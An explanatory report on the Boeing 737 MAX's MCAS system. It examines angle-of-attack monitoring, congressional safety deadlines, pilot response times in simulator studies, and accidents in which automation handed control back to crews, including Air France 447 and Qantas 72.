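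Boeing's engineers searched several million 737 NG and MAX flight records for vane failures and concluded that the monitors would have caught every one they found. This is encouraging, but it covers only past failures, and the engineers may have designed the monitors with some of them in mind. Boeing also gives no figure for how often the monitors would reject a healthy vane. On a large fleet even a low rate would matter, since each false rejection takes away a good sensor.

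### What changes for MCAS

Boeing's description does not cover MCAS, but the 2020 software suggests what could happen if the air data unit marks a broken vane's data as invalid. The computers would ignore that vane and let MCAS continue with the other one, as they already do when a sensor wire breaks. The monitors would thus detect a fault that would otherwise latch MCAS off, making MCAS fail-operational for a first vane fault.

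If the unit instead sends a default value that still counts as valid, the computers would keep comparing it with the working vane's reading. The two values could differ by more than 5.5 degrees in a real approach to a stall, and MCAS would latch off when the aircraft needed it. Boeing may have changed the MCAS logic to prevent this. The two cases show that better detection improves availability only if the function that receives the data can use it.

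MCAS would still need its other limits, in case the monitors failed to detect a second fault. Better sensing also would not prevent losses with other causes, such as a fault in the computers. If the pilots use the cutout switches, the computers detect that the trim motor no longer responds to Speed Trim commands and turn on the SPEED TRIM FAIL light, even if the vane data are good.

### The law and its deadlines

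Congress required two "safety enhancements" in the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023: a synthetic enhanced angle-of-attack system and a means of shutting off stall and overspeed warnings, or the equivalent of each. Boeing must pay for them, according to the FAA's notice to operators, *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*.

The deadlines run from 20 October 2026, when the FAA certified the MAX 10. This was about four years after the latest date Ky's estimate had implied for the synthetic sensor. The FAA's certification of the smaller MAX 7 in August 2026 did not start the deadlines.

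Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, writes that from October 2027 "any newly certificated 737 aircraft" must have the new protections. A reader could take this to mean new models, or every kind of 737. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), its official notice in the Federal Register, is more exact:

| From | Restriction | Aircraft affected |
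|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2027 | The FAA may not issue an original airworthiness certificate unless the aircraft's approved design includes the enhancements | Each newly built 737 MAX, of any model |
| 20 October 2029 | Nobody may operate the aircraft unless its approved design includes the enhancements and the aircraft itself conforms to that design | Every 737 MAX, including those already in service |

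An original airworthiness certificate covers an individual aircraft, whereas a type certificate covers a model. A MAX 8 that receives its airworthiness certificate in September 2027 may therefore fly without the enhancements for two more years, while an identical aircraft that receives its certificate in November 2027 must have them from the start.

The FAA's notice to operators applies these restrictions to aircraft registered in the United States. For other countries, Boeing's plans matter as much as American law. In *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026), Boeing said the system would be standard on the MAX 7 and MAX 10, and that the company would also add it to the other models in production and to the whole MAX fleet in service.

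The retrofit involves both software and hardware, including a new cockpit panel. In December 2025, the FAA told airlines to expect the installation instructions only after the MAX 10 is certified. Until an airline modifies an aircraft, a bird that breaks one of its vanes after takeoff will still cause a false stall warning and, once the flaps are up, make MCAS and Speed Trim switch off and stay off.

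## How quickly do pilots respond to a failure they did not expect?

Pilots often need more time to respond than aircraft designers have allowed. US flight-test guidance generally allows four seconds between a flight-control failure and the pilot's first corrective action. In simulator studies of runaway trim, most pilots took longer than that to do anything and several times longer to shut off the trim motor, with the slowest taking more than two minutes.

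### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing told the NTSB that it relied on four assumptions, among others, when it assessed MCAS failures in its engineering simulator:

1. Pilots readily recognize an uncommanded movement and can counter it by using the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
2. Countering the failure does not take exceptional skill or strength.
3. Pilots act immediately to relieve a heavy column, by trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
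4. Pilots follow the emergency procedures they have memorized.

Boeing's assumptions were the same for all its models and agreed with the regulations and the FAA's flight-test guide, but those documents are weak evidence of what pilots do. The regulation on augmentation systems requires manufacturers to make failures controllable without exceptional skill or strength, so a safety assessment should test whether they are controllable, not assume it. The flight-test guide explains that heavy forces count as short-lived because pilots will retrim at once, but it contains no data on whether pilots do so or whether they trim far enough.

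The assumption about strength is also doubtful. *Human Factors & Aviation Safety* (Endsley, 2019), testimony to Congress for a professional society of human factors researchers, cites an FAA study in which more than 60% of women and 15% to 65% of men, depending on age, could not exert the short-term force that the rules allow a design to require.

To test how pilots would respond, Boeing moved the simulator's stabilizer at the same rate and for the same length of time as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the column getting heavier and notice the nose dropping. Boeing wanted to study the response to the movement whatever its cause, so it did not simulate a faulty vane. As a result, the pilots did not have to deal with a stick shaker or messages about airspeed or altitude disagreement. When Boeing increased the authority of MCAS in March 2016, pilots evaluated it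 again in a motion simulator, and the hazard rating stayed the same.

Boeing concluded that a crew would recognize continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabilizer and follow the procedure for one. But MCAS trimmed for about nine seconds, stopped, and started again later, which looks less like the failure pilots had trained for.

Boeing's staff did discuss the missing alerts, according to internal emails from June 2016 quoted in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. A test pilot had noticed MCAS undoing his trim during a slow manoeuvre. One engineer did not consider this a safety problem, except that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input" and eventually end up with a large mistrim. At a meeting on 22 June, the participants considered what would happen if the angle-of-attack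 reading were falsely high. They decided against a redesign, partly because other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also react and MCAS was small in comparison. They therefore expected the stick shaker to activate in this failure, but saw that as a reason to worry less about MCAS.

### The ten-second finding

Boeing had evidence of slow responses as early as November 2012. In an email that month, an engineer described how two pilots reacted to a runaway stabilizer in the simulator during a wind-up turn, a steadily tightening turn. One pilot, with good teamwork in the cockpit, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switches and found the result "catastrophic". According to Boeing's later documents, the problem was that the pilot could no longer stop the aircraft from flying too fast.

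The engineer asked whether pilots who knew about MCAS would respond quickly enough to justify rating the failure as hazardous. The alternative was to assume that some would not and rate it as catastrophic. Boeing treated four seconds as a typical response time and kept the hazardous rating. Between 2015 and 2018, six versions of an internal document on MCAS included the finding that a response slower than ten seconds was catastrophic. Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it could find no record of sharing any of them with the FAA. The MAX's former chief project engineer learned of the finding only while preparing for his interview with the committee's staff in 2020.

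Only one pilot was slow, and the test was apparently more severe than a single MCAS command in the 2012 design, which could move the stabilizer only 0.6 degrees. Boeing's documents call the test a stabilizer runaway "to pilot reaction", so the stabilizer apparently kept moving until the pilot stopped it. At the rate MCAS uses, it would move 2.7 degrees in ten seconds, slightly more than the 2.5-degree command that Boeing introduced in 2016. This comparison is rough because the same movement has more effect at higher speed. The slow pilot, however, was a Boeing test pilot taking part in a hazard assessment, with much more reason to expect a failure than an airline pilot on a routine flight.

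The severity rating determined how reliable MCAS had to be. Boeing rated a false activation as major in normal flight and as hazardous in conditions such as the wind-up turn. To meet the hazardous target of 1 in 10 million, it factored in the 1 in 1,000 chance of being in such conditions, so the system itself could fail about once in 10,000 hours. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by regulators from several countries, noted that this was not the industry's standard method. With a catastrophic rating, Boeing would also have had to show that no single failure could cause a false activation, which would have been very hard because MCAS relied on one vane.

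### Where the four seconds come from

The FAA's flight-test guidance usually allows one second for the pilot to recognize a failure and three more to react. Test pilots wait this long before they recover the aircraft, to imitate an ordinary pilot's delay. Manufacturers also assume this delay when they design aircraft. In four seconds, MCAS moves the stabilizer by a little over 1 degree, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily.

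The FAA's guidance on autopilots assumes a delay that depends on the phase of flight. *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, by Sherry and Bashatah, lists the delay as three seconds in climb, cruise and descent, one second in manoeuvring flight and on approach, and none just before touchdown. The shorter times are based on the idea that pilots watch the aircraft more closely in those phases. A manufacturer only has to justify a recognition time of less than one second, so it can use the standard value even for a failure that is hard to notice.

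The three-second figure dates back at least to FAA guidance from 1968, when crews constantly monitored their autopilots. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the figure. *Automation in General Aviation* (Beringer and Harris, 1997) mentions a suggestion that the figure came from research on airline pilots at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in the 1960s. If so, it once had some basis, but in research on pilots of very different aircraft.

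According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, an FAA office started a review of MCAS in January 2019. The draft found that Boeing had complied with the certification requirements but implied that the assumed pilot reaction times were wrong. Managers were still reviewing the draft when Ethiopian 302 became the second MAX to crash, and the FAA never finished it.

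### How long pilots take in simulators

A pilot has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and finish correcting it, but the certification figure covers only the time to the first corrective action. A crew that starts pulling on the column after four seconds may still need much longer to find the cutout switches.

Beringer and Harris, of an FAA research institute, measured these stages in a simulator set up as a Piper Malibu, a light propeller aircraft. They told the pilots that the research was about routine autopilot use. Each pilot then faced four malfunctions during a flight of just over an hour.

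In the first study, of 29 pilots, one of the four failures was a trim motor that ran nose-up. In the second study, of 24 pilots, the motor ran nose-down. Pilots could stop the motor temporarily by holding down a button, but had to pull a circuit breaker to stop it for good. Similarly, the MAX crews could interrupt MCAS with the trim switch but needed the cutout switches to end it.

In the nose-down case, the median pilot took 6.1 seconds to act and 16.1 seconds to pull the circuit breaker. Thirteen of the 24 pilots did not recover. They either exceeded the aircraft's speed limit or were still descending fast within 100 feet of the ground when the researchers froze the simulator. Half of the pilots had a warning tone for this failure, but it made no apparent difference, since seven of the 13 who did not recover had it. In the first study, two pilots never heard the tone, possibly because of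 hearing loss.

The same 24 pilots did much better with other malfunctions. When the autopilot suddenly rolled the aircraft at 12 to 15 degrees per second, all 24 recovered. Their median response time was 3.1 seconds, and the slowest was 4.9 seconds. Four seconds is therefore a fair estimate of the response time to a sudden, obvious failure with a simple remedy.

In another case, the attitude indicator slowly drifted, and the autopilot followed it into a bank. The pilots took an average of 22 seconds to level the wings and 59 seconds to identify the faulty instrument, but again all of them recovered. They could regain control before they understood the problem because levelling the wings works whatever the cause. With a runaway trim motor, pulling on the column helps for a while, but the force needed keeps growing until the pilot finds the cause.

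Half of the pilots in the second study held an airline transport pilot licence, the most advanced kind, but the median pilot had last trained on an autopilot three years earlier. Airline crews train on such systems as a rule, and two pilots can share the work. Even so, limited evidence suggests that airline crews are slow too. The Senate Commerce Committee's *QRC Sim Testing* (2019) is an email, apparently from an FAA inspector, about three Southwest Airlines crews in a 737 NG simulator. The crews had just finished a training session and agreed to one more exercise. They knew that they would face a failure on their quick-reference checklist, but not which one. The table compares their times with those in the light aircraft:

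| Pilots | Failure | Time to first response | Time to cut the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beringer and Harris, first study | Nose-up trim runaway | Median 6.9 seconds | Median 23.5 seconds |
| Beringer and Harris, second study | Nose-down trim runaway | Median 6.1 seconds | Median 16.1 seconds |
| Three Southwest crews | Runaway stabilizer trim | 7, 9 and 11 seconds | 49, 53 and 62 seconds |

For the Southwest crews, the first figure is the time they took to recognize the failure and call for the checklist. The inspector thought recognition was slow partly because 737 pilots are used to Speed Trim turning the wheel. Much of the later delay came from Southwest's procedure, which had pilots read the steps from a card, whereas Boeing's manual required crews to perform them from memory. According to the email, a test pilot who did work from memory in a recent MAX test took 16 seconds to complete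 the steps, with a catastrophic result. The inspector acknowledged that three crews were too few for a statistical conclusion.

### Test pilots and airline pilots

Aircraft manufacturers rely heavily on test pilots, who may respond differently from the people who will fly the aircraft in service. Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Test Pilot and Airline Pilot Differences in Facing Unexpected Events*, compared eight of each in an Airbus A320 simulator:

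| Event | Response measured | Test pilots | Airline pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind shear, with a warning | Full thrust | 4.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Jammed stabilizer, with a warning | Trying the trim | 5.5 seconds | 4.9 seconds |
| Blocked airspeed probes, which pilots had to detect themselves | Levelling the aircraft | 23.4 seconds | 42.6 seconds |

Test pilots and airline pilots responded about equally fast when a warning named the problem, but the airline pilots took almost twice as long as the test pilots when they had to discover it themselves. The events also required different actions, and levelling an aircraft takes longer than pushing a lever or pressing a switch. The test pilots had more flying experience too, averaging about 10,700 hours against 7,300. Still, the comparison suggests that test pilots' response times are a poor guide to airline pilots' when a failure is hard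 to identify, as it was on the MAX flights.

Pilots' responses depend on expectation as well as skill. In a 2013 study for NASA, Casner, Geven and Williams compared how active airline pilots responded to abnormal events in familiar and unfamiliar settings. According to Zheng and colleagues, the pilots responded consistently and to accepted standards when an event came in a familiar form. The Joint Authorities Technical Review adds that, even when the pilots expected the event, they took substantially longer than the time assumed in the FAA's guidance. These findings are compatible because a pilot can perform a procedure correctly and still need more than four seconds.

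### What simulators leave out

Most simulator studies probably underestimate how long pilots take to respond on airline flights, because pilots in a simulator expect trouble. Zheng and colleagues told their participants to deal with unexpected events. Beringer and Harris disguised the purpose of their research, but a pilot who has just had one malfunction will be watching for the next. A simulator can also slow pilots' responses. The one that Beringer and Harris used did not move, so pilots could not feel the start of a sudden roll. It also lacked the real autopilot's protection against runaway trim, which disconnects the autopilot.

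Recordings from real flights avoid these problems. McCollum's *First-Time Measures of Pilot Performance Have Potential to Transform Aviation Safety* describes how researchers at MITRE, which runs a research centre for the FAA, searched data from 30 million flights over five years and selected 16,000 records of stalls and of aircraft that came too close together. They used data on alerts and control movements to time each step of the crew's response, then compared these times with the time available.

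The article gives no response times, so it does not show how inaccurate the certification figure is. Its method also cannot distinguish a pilot who spends ten seconds thinking from one who has noticed nothing, because a recorder captures what pilots do and not when they notice something.

### How a limit on movement gives pilots more time

In a continuous runaway, every second of delay adds to the mistrim. If the function stops by itself, the mistrim stops growing however long the pilot takes. Suppose the stabilizer starts at 6 units and moves nose-down at the MCAS rate until the pilot intervenes:

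| Delay | Continuous runaway | One 2.5-degree command |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds, as in certification | 1.1° | 1.1° |
| 10 seconds, like Boeing's slower pilot | 2.7° | 2.5° |
| 16 seconds, like the test pilot in 2019 | 4.3° | 2.5° |
| 49 seconds, like the fastest Southwest crew | 6°, at the nose-down stop | 2.5° |

If the function can command trim only once, and by a limited amount, a pilot who takes 49 seconds to respond faces the same mistrim as one who takes ten, but has to hold the column for longer. The original MCAS started again about every 15 seconds on Lion Air 610, so it would have commanded trim a fourth time before a crew that took 49 seconds reached the cutout switches.

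The redesigned MCAS therefore depends much less on the pilot diagnosing a failure quickly, but the pilot must still be able to hold the aircraft after one full MCAS command, even if other things are going wrong.

### Startle and surprise

Startle and surprise are different responses, although people often use the words interchangeably. Startle is a brief reflex to a sudden stimulus, such as a loud noise, and a startled pilot mainly needs a few seconds to recover. Surprise is a slower response to events that do not fit what a person expected. It lasts until the person finds a new explanation, so a surprised pilot needs information.

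Startle probably explains little of the delay on the MAX flights. The captain's stick shaker started as Lion Air 610 lifted off, about two minutes before MCAS first acted, so any reflex it caused would have ended well before then. A reflex is also too short to explain the delays of 30 seconds or more in the experiments. But none of these experiments measured startle directly, and it may matter more in failures that begin with a sudden loud noise.

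There is better evidence that surprise impairs pilots' responses. Zheng and colleagues found the longest delays when pilots had to work out for themselves what was wrong. Endsley cites a NASA study in which pilots responded correctly to 86% of the "textbook" emergencies they had trained for but only 7% of those they had not trained for. Her testimony does not give the number of cases or the standard for a correct response. The untrained emergencies may also have been harder, so the lack of training may not explain the whole difference.

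The original MCAS was especially likely to confuse pilots of the first MAX aircraft. It acted without a command from the pilot and gave little feedback, and pilots did not fully know how it worked. According to Endsley, confusion about automation is most likely when these three conditions combine.

Endsley argues that pilots need practice in detecting and handling a failure as well as a written description of it. Fortune (2020) reported that a senior pilot at Ethiopian Airlines emailed the company's crews about the runaway procedure within two days of Boeing's notice in November 2018. Even so, when the crew of Ethiopian 302 used the cutout switches, the aircraft was still out of trim.

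### Losing track while automation does the work

People understand a task less well when they watch a machine do it than when they do it themselves, and they are poor at staying alert while nothing happens. Endsley describes the result as a conundrum in which a more reliable automatic system leaves its operators less prepared to take over when it fails. She bases this on decades of research across several industries, so the general effect has strong support.

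This effect is a poor explanation for the slow response to MCAS, because the pilots were flying by hand and were already pulling on the column and pressing the trim switch when MCAS acted. It is a much better explanation for slow responses when an autopilot disconnects after hours of quiet cruise.

But the Ethiopian crew may have lost track of a different automatic system, the autothrottle, which controls engine power. It left the engines at a high setting, and the aircraft passed its selected speed of 238 knots and reached about 340. The high speed made the trim wheel much harder to turn. Endsley thinks the pilots probably relied on the autothrottle and stopped noticing their speed. Her explanation is plausible, especially given their workload, but it is an inference from a preliminary accident report.

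### Fading manual skill

Pilots who mostly use automation get less practice at flying by hand, and newer pilots may never fully develop the skill. Endsley cites the 2009 Colgan Air crash as an example of poor manual flying. Zheng and colleagues found that test pilots held the correct pitch more accurately than airline pilots after wind shear, with average errors of 2.3 and 3.6 degrees respectively. Practice may explain the difference, but the study did not measure how much the pilots had recently flown by hand.

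The link between practice and speed is less clear. In the first study by Beringer and Harris, pilots who had recently experienced an autopilot failure responded faster to three of the four malfunctions. But pilots with more recent instruction and instrument practice were slower to disconnect the autopilot in one of the roll failures. Many of them overpowered the autopilot and kept flying while they looked for the cause. In the second study, there was no significant relationship between experience and performance. Practice with the particular failure seems to help more than flying hours in general.

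Pilots can reasonably try to diagnose a mild fault before switching off the system, but this is dangerous in a trim runaway, where the aircraft becomes harder to hold each second. Training pilots to disconnect first would remove the delay caused by diagnosis only if they recognize that the failure requires it.

### Competing alerts

The NTSB concluded in 2019 that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses to MCAS. On the two Lion Air flights and the Ethiopian Airlines flight where MCAS activated in error, a false reading from one angle-of-attack vane set off several warnings at once. The Ethiopian crew also received a Master Caution alert.

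The airspeed and altitude messages led to different checklists from the one for a runaway stabilizer. Nothing in the cockpit showed the crew that the symptoms had a single cause or which action was most urgent. An FAA team had noted in 1996 that secondary warnings could make it hard for a crew to identify the main failure.

The NTSB reviewed research suggesting that competing alerts can exceed a person's mental capacity and narrow their attention. Pilots then respond late or deal with the wrong problem first. This fits Lion Air 610, where the first officer worked through a checklist for unreliable airspeed while the captain countered the nose-down trim. The false stick shaker was especially distracting because it warned of a stall, which pilots correct by lowering the nose, when the real danger was that the nose was already going down.

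The explanation that false alerts delayed the pilots' response is strong but has not been tested directly. Investigators can show that the alerts were present and that the pilots responded late, but the crews also lacked knowledge of MCAS and practice with the failure. To separate these causes, researchers would have to give similar crews the same stabilizer movement with and without the false alerts. Boeing's original tests covered only the case without them. The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure whenever they assume the pilot will respond immediately.

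### Are pilots a poor backup?

The claim that pilots are a poor backup often rests on accidents, which are a biased sample. Endsley cites Boeing data on accidents in which crews flew a controllable aircraft into the ground. In 26% of them, the pilot responded slowly, wrongly or not at all to the ground-proximity warning. These data show that warnings sometimes fail, but not how often they work, because they exclude flights on which the pilot responded in time to avoid an accident. Researchers who recreated another accident found that 10 of 12 pilots made the same error as the original crew. This is good evidence against blaming the crew, but the researchers had chosen a situation they already knew could lead pilots into error.

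Successful recoveries are harder to count than accidents. The crew of Lion Air 043 landed safely with the same fault that led to the aircraft's crash the next day, although they needed several minutes and the help of an off-duty pilot. The captain of Lion Air 610 kept control through 21 MCAS commands. Beringer and Harris suspected, from what their participants told them, that most brief losses of control go unreported. The Joint Authorities Technical Review credited aviation's safety record directly to human capabilities. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it usefully balances the accident statistics.

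The 24 pilots in the light-aircraft simulator handled some failures much better than others, so a general verdict would be misleading. All of them recovered from a violent roll, a false attitude display and a slow pitch error, but only 11 of them recovered from nose-down trim. They failed mostly when their first natural response left the cause in place and the aircraft soon became harder to control.

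Sherry and Bashatah propose judging each failure separately. Engineers would estimate, as ranges, how long a crew needs to respond and how long it has before harm occurs, then calculate how often the crew would finish too late. They suggest accepting a design if this happens in fewer than 0.1% of cases. Nose-down trim in the light-aircraft study, with 13 failures in 24 attempts, would far exceed that limit.

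Even if no crew failed, researchers would need about 3,000 independent trials to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.1%. Simulator trials with a handful of crews can reveal a serious flaw but cannot establish a rate that low. Recorded flights might establish it for malfunctions that are common enough to appear in the data.

Even a very reliable pilot may not be enough alone. If a fault occurred once in 100,000 flight hours and pilots failed to deal with it once in 1,000 times, it would destroy an aircraft once in 100 million hours, ten times as often as the rules allow for a catastrophic failure. If pilots failed as often as they did with nose-down trim in the light aircraft, the fault would destroy an aircraft about once in 185,000 hours.

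## What has happened when automation handed over control during a fault?

Handovers during a fault have gone wrong in several ways. On Air France 447, the autopilot disconnected while the aircraft was flying steadily, and the pilots then stalled it. On American Eagle 4184 and Sriwijaya Air 182, the autopilot disconnected when the aircraft was already close to rolling out of control. On Qantas 72, the autopilot disconnected but the flight control computers kept acting on false data. None of these functions stopped because it had reached a limit on its number of interventions, so the four flights are evidence about handovers but not about such limits.

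| Flight | What triggered the handover | State of the aircraft | What the crew was told | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Eagle 4184, 1994 | Ice disturbed the airflow over the wings | Close to an uncommanded roll | General warnings about icing before the flight | Almost none | 68 deaths |
| Qantas 72, 2008 | One data unit sent false values | Level and undamaged | Many warnings, most of them false | 2 minutes to the first pitch-down | 119 injured, no deaths |
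| Air France 447, 2009 | Ice crystals blocked the speed probes | Level and steady | An autopilot alarm, but no message about airspeed | 46 seconds to the lasting stall warning | 228 deaths |
| Sriwijaya Air 182, 2021 | A throttle lever did not move | Turning, with uneven thrust | Signs on the instruments and levers | 23 seconds from the start of the descent to impact | 62 deaths |

### A steady aircraft and an abrupt disconnection

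Air France 447, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet on the night of 1 June 2009. The captain had just gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in charge. According to the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), ice crystals probably blocked the aircraft's three Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure air pressure so the computers can calculate airspeed.

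The A330 compares three airspeeds and rejects one that differs too much from the other two. This protects it against a single bad probe, but on this flight all three iced up. Within a few seconds the pilots lost the autopilot, the autothrust (Airbus's name for an autothrottle) and the normal mode of the flight controls. In normal mode, the computers prevent a stall even if the pilot pulls the sidestick all the way back, but the mode that replaced it, called alternate law, lacks this protection.

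The aircraft was in no immediate danger. A gust rolled it 8 degrees to the right in two seconds, but the BEA's simulation showed that its pitch and altitude would have changed little if the pilots had done nothing. Instead, the co-pilot flying pulled the nose up sharply and kept making nose-up inputs.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | The stall warning sounds briefly |
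| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left airspeed display is correct again, with the aircraft at about 37,000 feet and climbing |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

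The pilots received no message that the airspeeds disagreed. The screen listed failed systems and a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have made the pilots worry more about flying too fast than about stalling. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the sustained stall warning. The flight director, a pair of bars that show a pilot how to steer, disappeared and came back several times. When the sustained stall warning began, the bars indicated that the pilots should raise the nose slightly, although they needed to lower it.

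Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning, which was also misleading once the aircraft had stalled. The computers treat angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured airspeed is below 60 knots, which silences the warning. When the co-pilot at the controls lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling back, and the warning stopped.

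Automatic trim made the stall worse. The aircraft was in trim when the crew took over, but the automatic trim kept working. It followed the co-pilot's mistaken inputs and moved the stabilizer from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute. The stabilizer stayed there until impact, leaving the aircraft far out of trim.

The BEA attributes the first sharp pull partly to startle, but finds it much harder to explain why the co-pilot kept pulling. He may have been following the flight director, trying to climb out of the cloud or too overloaded to notice the pitch. Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude.

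Engineers had rated a loss of airspeed data as a major failure because they assumed, much as Boeing did for MCAS, that pilots would control the aircraft and quickly recognize the problem. The BEA concluded that the accident did not bear out these assumptions. It also noted that the two were linked, because pilots who have lost control of the flight path are less able to work out what has failed.

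### Autopilots that hid an imbalance

An autopilot can counter a growing force on the controls without the pilots feeling it. The aircraft seems steady until the autopilot disconnects, and the pilots must then suddenly counter the full force themselves.

American Eagle 4184 was an ATR 72, a twin-propeller airliner, flying from Indianapolis to Chicago on 31 October 1994. While it was in a holding pattern, ice built up on its wings behind the inflatable strips that break ice off the front edge, according to *AT73, en-route, Roselawn IN USA, 1994*, a summary of the investigation. The crew did not know that the icing was worse than the aircraft was certified for.

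The autopilot was flying the aircraft down to 8,000 feet when the crew retracted the flaps. A wing with its flaps retracted needs a higher angle of attack to produce the same lift, which may have brought the disturbed airflow closer to separating from the wing. According to the FAA's *Avions de Transport Regional 72-212*, the air then separated in front of the ailerons, the hinged surfaces near the wingtips that roll the aircraft, and the ailerons moved without a command. Air normally pushes a deflected aileron back towards its middle position, but here the force reversed.

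The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft rolled rapidly to an extreme attitude that the pilots had not been trained to recover from. Even a quick response might have failed, because the aircraft was already going out of control when they took over.

The accident agencies disagreed about how much warning the crew had. The BEA argued that the direct cause was the crew's failure to follow company policy and leave the icing conditions. It said the airline and its crews had been told that the autopilot could disconnect itself in severe icing and that the aircraft could then roll. But it acknowledged that neither the manufacturer nor any of the authorities had foreseen the aileron force reversal. The NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (1996) also examined wider problems, including how crews receive warnings of hazardous weather, the rules for certifying aircraft for flight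 in icing, and training for unusual attitudes.

The BEA's criticism of the decision to stay in the ice is fair, but it does little to show that the handover was manageable. A general warning that an autopilot may disconnect gives a pilot no information about how much force it is holding when it does.

On Sriwijaya Air 182, uneven engine thrust caused the imbalance. The Boeing 737-500 took off from Jakarta on 9 January 2021 with 62 people on board. During the climb, the autothrottle commanded less power, but the right throttle lever did not move back, FlightGlobal reported from the Indonesian investigation. Each further reduction affected only the left engine. The right engine's greater thrust tended to turn and roll the aircraft to the left while the autopilot was flying it through a turn.

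The autothrottle's computer had a monitor that was supposed to disengage the autothrottle when thrust became uneven. The monitor detected this from the positions of the spoilers, panels that rise on one wing to help the aircraft roll. A raised spoiler can mean that the autopilot is countering uneven thrust. The autothrottle did not disengage in time, which allowed the imbalance to grow. The investigators believe that a false spoiler signal kept the monitor from working as designed.

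The autopilot then disengaged at about 10,700 feet, and the aircraft rolled more than 45 degrees to the left, according to AIN's *SJ-182 Crash Highlights Throttle Failure and Crew Error* (2022). It hit the sea 23 seconds after it began to descend, falling at an average of about 28,000 feet a minute.

The pilots could have noticed the problem earlier from the engine readings, throttle lever positions and bank angle. KNKT's *Final Report B735 (PK-CLC)* (2022) concluded that they were not paying attention to their main flight instruments. The Jakarta Post's *Sriwijaya Air 2021 crash due to mechanical problems, final probe report says* (2022) reported that the chief investigator also cited complacency and confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits one's expectations.

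The evidence for what the pilots were thinking is weaker than that for the mechanical fault. The cockpit recorder did not capture the captain's voice, so KNKT had difficulty analysing what happened in the cockpit, according to The Daily Star's *2021 Sriwijaya air crash*.

Sriwijaya could legally have flown the aircraft without an autothrottle. The New Daily's *Faulty throttle, poor pilot monitoring led to Indonesian plane crash* (2022) explains that the rules do not require a working one because pilots can move the levers by hand. Doing so with the autothrottle switched off would have been routine. It was much more dangerous to fly with an autothrottle that controlled only one of the two engines, especially while the autopilot concealed the effect.

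This supports latching a function off as soon as a fault appears, but also shows that the monitor needs good data. The redesigned MCAS has a maximum command limit that guards against a similar build-up.

### A function that kept acting

Qantas 72 was an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008. At 12:40 local time, one of its three air data units began to send short bursts of false values, or spikes, to other systems. Two seconds later the autopilot disconnected, and the captain took over. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of Australia's transport safety agency, the ATSB, shows that he did not have full control. His sidestick commands still went through the flight control computers before reaching the elevators, and those computers were still using the faulty unit's data.

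Two minutes after the spikes began, the computers commanded the elevators to push the nose down for less than two seconds. The captain pulled back on the sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. The nose reached 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and the movement threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and again the captain's sidestick had no effect at first.

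The A330 has three angle-of-attack values, as many critics wanted for MCAS. Its computers normally averaged the first two. If either differed too much from the other values, the computers used a stored earlier value for 1.2 seconds. This handled a single spike well, but the computers could still use a false value from a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first.

The timer thus let a false value through, even though the other two sensors were healthy and provided enough information to identify it. The rule for using the sensors did not cover this pattern. On Air France 447, by contrast, the comparison worked as designed, but ice had affected all three probes.

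The crew received confusing information throughout the flight. False stall and overspeed warnings sounded repeatedly, and fault messages scrolled past too quickly for the pilots to deal with them. None of the early messages indicated a problem with the flight controls. The captain compared instruments, decided his own display was unreliable, and flew by the first officer's display and the standby instruments.

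After the second pitch-down, automatic trim also stopped working. The crew received no message about this, but the captain noticed and began to trim by hand. The controls were in alternate law, but the pilots thought they had changed to direct law, the most basic mode. Alternate law does not provide the usual protection against a high angle of attack, so a third pitch-down may have become less likely, though the pilots had no way of knowing that.

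The crew spoke to the airline's maintenance staff by satellite phone. The staff noticed that the fault messages all involved one air data unit but at first recommended no action. They later suggested switching off one of the flight control computers, which did not stop the messages or warnings. The ATSB found that a unit with this fault continued to send false data until someone shut it down.

The crew diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia. The captain descended cautiously in wide turns, and the crew checked the flight controls above 10,000 feet, in case the nose dropped again. They landed 47 minutes after the second pitch-down. The crew coped well, but they could fly the aircraft without finding the cause, because it responded normally after each false command ended.

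A limit of one command would have prevented the second pitch-down but not the first, which was more violent. Preventing the injuries would have required stopping the false data from producing any command, and Airbus later redesigned the software that processes angle-of-attack data.

### Why the outcomes differed

The time available does not by itself explain which crews recovered. The Air France pilots had 46 seconds before the lasting stall warning, and at first they only had to hold a normal cruise attitude. The Qantas pilots had two minutes before the first pitch-down, but they had no sign that it was coming and so could not prevent it.

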